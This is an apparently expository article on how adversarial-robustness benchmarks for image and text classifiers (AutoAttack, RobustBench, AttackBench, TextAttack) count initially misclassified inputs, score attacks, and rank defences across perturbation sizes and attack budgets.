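AutoAttack's code first runs the classifier on all the unmodified inputs and marks the correctly classified ones as robust. It then runs each attack only on inputs still marked robust, and removes the mark from any input the classifier mislabels under attack. At the end, it divides the number of inputs still marked robust by the total number of inputs. Inputs misclassified at the start therefore stay in the denominator but are never attacked, so no attack can turn them into correct answers.

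For L2 and L∞, standard AutoAttack first runs APGD with cross-entropy, then APGD with targeted DLR, aimed at nine classes in turn. It then runs a targeted version of FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and finally Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. In the example, the first attack might reduce the number of robust inputs from 800 to 560. The second would then run only on those 560, so the success rates logged for later attacks cover only the inputs on which the earlier ones failed.

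Taken literally, the paper's definitions would give a robust accuracy of 70%, whereas the code gives 50%. Croce and Hein define an adversarial example only for a point that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy as the percentage of points for which the attack found no adversarial example, so the 200 initial errors would count as robust.

AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two classifiers, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. These gaps illustrate how much the original evaluations could overestimate robustness when their attacks failed.

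RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its main ranking, so it treats initial errors the same way. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard covers more than 120 defences and gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy for each. The best known accuracy is the lowest one found, since another attack may have found adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. RobustBench also accepts evaluations that use attacks designed for a particular defence.

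AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, uses distances instead. It defines the success rate at budget ε as the share of all inputs with a successful perturbation no larger than ε. Robust accuracy is one minus that share. Because robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals clean accuracy, inputs the model already misclassifies must have a distance of zero, so they count as successes at every budget.

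The printed algorithm passes every input to the attack without first checking whether the model already misclassifies it. For the definition to hold, the attack or the surrounding software has to record a misclassified input as a success without modifying it. The paper's appendix also gives a different constraint for minimum-norm attacks, which requires the prediction to differ from the original prediction. Under this constraint, an input the model already misclassifies would still need a nonzero perturbation, and robust accuracy at ε = 0 would be 100%.

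TextAttack, a library for attacks on text classifiers, has a goal function that by default counts an attack as successful when the predicted class differs from the true one. A text that is already misclassified passes this test unchanged, so code that uses the function has to test the unmodified text first to separate existing errors from those the attack causes. An optional score threshold replaces the label test. With a threshold of 0.5, a true-class score of 0.4 counts as success even if it is still the highest score and the classification is therefore correct.

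| Tool | Treatment of an initial error |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | not attacked, counts as an error |
| RobustBench | same as AutoAttack |
| AttackBench | distance zero by definition, counts as a success |
| TextAttack | goal already met, later treatment depends on the surrounding code |

### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà and colleagues wanted to compare attacks across all perturbation sizes. For each model, they plot robust accuracy against ε and measure the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They also build a reference curve from the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each input. If ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, an attack's score on that model is

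optimality = (a × ε₀ − area for the attack) / (a × ε₀ − area for the reference)

where a is again the clean accuracy. (The printed formula has robust accuracy at ε₀ in place of a, but the explanation beside it refers to clean accuracy.) An attack that always matches the reference scores 100%, and one that finds nothing up to ε₀ scores 0%.

In an example with five inputs, one is an initial error. The smallest known distances for the other four are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attack being scored finds 1, 2, 4 and 6. With ε₀ = 4 and a = 0.8, a × ε₀ is 3.2. The area up to ε₀ is the mean distance over all five inputs, with the initial error counted as 0 and every value capped at 4. This is 2.0 for the reference and 2.2 for the attack. Subtracting each from 3.2 gives 1.2 and 1.0, so the score is 1.0/1.2, or about 83%.

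Leaving out the initial error changes the areas but not the score, because (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) is also about 83%. Initial errors have no effect on optimality as long as every attack records them at zero. The last input has no effect either, because its smallest known distance equals ε₀. The score would be the same whether the attack found 4, found 6 or failed completely, whereas missing an easy input would lower it considerably.

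The benchmark used five CIFAR-10 models with the full test set, and four ImageNet models with 5,000 images. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Fixed-budget attacks divided these passes among ten runs at different values of ε to find the smallest ε that worked. Once an attack reached the limit, the software returned the correct label and a zero gradient to stop further progress, but kept the best adversarial example found.

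The next table gives the highest mean score for each norm. σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack for L0. PDPGD updates the perturbation and the constraint's weight together.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| L∞ | APGD with several targets, 97.6% | APGD with several targets, 99.2% |

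APGD did well even though it was designed for a fixed budget and had to use its passes on repeated runs. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks found smaller perturbations on some images.

Scores varied widely between implementations of the same attack. On CIFAR-10 with L1, the original APGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART used five random starts per run instead of one, which left fewer passes for trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet with L∞, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the AdvLib version 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy and the AdvLib version used DLR. A low score can therefore reflect the implementation more than the algorithm.

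They also report the success rate with no limit on the perturbation, which should be 100% because an unlimited attacker could replace the image. One implementation of BB, an attack that starts from an input that already meets the goal, reached only 38% on CIFAR-10 with L2. Some of those successes may be images the model misclassified before the attack. The original BB code crashes if any image in the batch is still classified correctly after initialisation.

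The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but its own breakdown lists 510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet, or 650 in all.

### Ranking defences across perturbation sizes

Optimality is a metric for comparing attacks, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis and colleagues, July 2026) uses similar curves to rank defences as well. It tests 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences, with 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm.

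Scionis and colleagues' attack ensembles generally came closer than AutoAttack to the smallest known perturbations on the 13 defences held back for testing. AutoAttack gives only one point on the curve per run, so they ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve bends upward, these lines lie above it, which makes AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is.

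The results were more mixed at RobustBench's usual budgets, which need no such interpolation. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-back defences.

| Norm | Defences where the ensemble was at least as strong | Mean reduction in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| L2 | 13 | 1.5 points |
| L∞ | 5 | −0.2 points |

AutoAttack was therefore slightly stronger for L∞ on average. The number of queries it makes also depends on the model, because it stops attacking an image once the classifier misclassifies it. For L∞, it used 192 queries on a defence with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%.

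The ranking of the defences depended strongly on ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε and ranked the CIFAR-10 defences by AutoAttack's L2 results, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under L∞. So a defence that leads at the usual ε may fall behind at a larger one.

To avoid choosing one value of ε, they divide the area under a defence's curve by the area under a "defence frontier". For each image, the frontier uses the largest distance that the ensemble needed on any of the defences. If one model misclassifies an image from the start and another resists up to a distance of 2, the frontier uses 2 for that image, while the first model's own curve uses 0. Lower clean accuracy therefore lowers a defence's score, although it doesn't affect an attack's optimality.

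The choice of norm matters at least as much as the choice of ε. These are the ranks of four of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences:

| Norm used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| L1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| L2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| L∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |

RobustBench ranks defences only under L2 and L∞, and would not reveal the first model's strength against changes to a few pixels.

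Scionis and colleagues suggest saving computation by rejecting a new defence early if its robust-accuracy curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve, so they conclude that the new defence is less robust at every perturbation size. This holds when both defences are evaluated with their ensemble, but the curves are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and a different attack could lower the established defence's curve below the new one's. This is a particular concern for defences that hide useful gradients, because the ensembles contain only white-box gradient attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not evaluate such defences faithfully.

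### Separating the initial margin from what the attack removes

Giving an attack more steps can also change a ranking, even when ε stays the same. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into features, in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (September 2026). "Budget" here mainly means the number of attack steps. They trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder. ViT-B/16 withstood a 10-step attack on 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly, but a 200-step attack on only 8.4%. The share for DINO ViT-S/16 fell by only 2.0 points.

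For each correctly classified image, Huang and colleagues take the true class's logit minus that of the strongest wrong class. This quantity, M, is positive before the attack, the opposite sign from the margin U. They then record three drops in it. L is the largest drop that a linear approximation predicts within the allowed perturbation size, D₁ is the drop after one step in the predicted direction, and D_k is the largest drop found by a k-step attack or that single step. Dividing by L gives three coordinates:

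- λ = M / L, the initial margin
- κ = (L − D₁) / L, the amount by which the single step falls short of the prediction
- ρ_k = (D_k − D₁) / L, the extra drop that the k-step attack finds, which they call drift

The remaining margin, also divided by L, is

m_k = λ + κ − 1 − ρ_k

In the original cat photograph, cat leads dog by 1.5, so M is 1.5. Suppose L is 1.0, and one step reduces the margin by 0.7, ten steps by 1.2 and 200 steps by 1.6. Then λ is 1.5, κ is 0.3 and the drift ρ₁₀ is 0.5. The remaining margin m₁₀ is 0.3, so the image passes. After 200 steps, drift is 0.9 and the remaining margin is −0.1, so it fails. Of the three coordinates, only drift changed, because λ and κ don't depend on the number of steps.

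The calculation still compares the scores for cat and dog even if fox now scores higher than both. An image can therefore pass this test even though the classifier no longer outputs cat. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis using the highest-scoring wrong class for each perturbed image, and the results changed little.

Across the 42 encoders, the share of images that passed after 10 steps did not predict how many more would fail after 200. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.006. The median initial margin λ did not predict these later failures either (−0.020), but median drift after 10 steps had a correlation of 0.811 with them. An interval that accounts for many of the encoders belonging to the same families runs from 0.42 to 0.95. On 11 further encoders, the correlation between drift and later failures was 0.882.

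For an image with low drift after 10 steps, the attack has already achieved nearly all the drop that a short search can add after the first step. High drift means that the search direction is still improving, and it often improves further with more steps. This difference matters even among images in similar positions after 10 steps. On one encoder, Huang and colleagues selected images whose total drop was close to L and whose initial margins fell in the same range. Those with low κ and low drift withstood the 200-step attack 91.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for those with high κ and high drift.

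Drift can thus help an evaluator decide which models need a longer test. The 200-step attacks took up to 41 GPU-hours, compared with about 2 for the 10-step attacks. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points when the attack was lengthened from 10 to 200 steps. If an evaluator can run the longer attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17, while choosing by highest pass rate finds 5. Random choice would find between four and five on average.

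Drift was also somewhat predictive of failures at larger perturbations. Encoders with more drift at an L2 distance of 0.10 tended to have more images that passed at that distance but failed at 0.15, with a rank correlation of 0.727. The correlation was at least 0.5 for nine of the ten pairs of distances tested.

The main results apply to ordinary encoders and small perturbations, with an L2 limit of 0.25. At that limit, increasing the attack from 10 to 200 steps produced no losses in four encoders trained for robustness. Their initial margins were much larger relative to L than those of matching ordinary encoders, so the test could not show whether drift predicts losses among robust models at the larger limits used elsewhere.

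### Different models, different correct inputs

Huang and colleagues started with the same 994 images for every encoder, but the number classified correctly ranged from 851 to 975. A 50% pass rate among correctly classified images would mean a robust accuracy of 42.8% for the least accurate encoder and 49.0% for the most accurate.

Multiplying by clean accuracy corrects the denominator, but the success rates are still not comparable, because they are measured on different images. Suppose model A labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack fools it on 450 of them, a success rate of 50%. Model B labels 800 of the same 900 correctly, and the attack fools it on 360, or 45%. If 360 of the attack's successes on A are also among the 800 shared images, the attack succeeds on 45% of those images for both models. The difference in the overall rates comes from the other 100 images, where the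 attack fools A on 90 and B is wrong even without an attack.

An evaluator can compare success rates on the images that all models classify correctly, as Nie and colleagues did with four models. Huang and colleagues did this separately for each of the four robust encoders and its ordinary counterpart, which left 3,432 shared images in total. In the example, this method would correctly show no difference between A and B on the shared images, but it would miss A's higher robust accuracy on the full test set (45% versus 44% for B).
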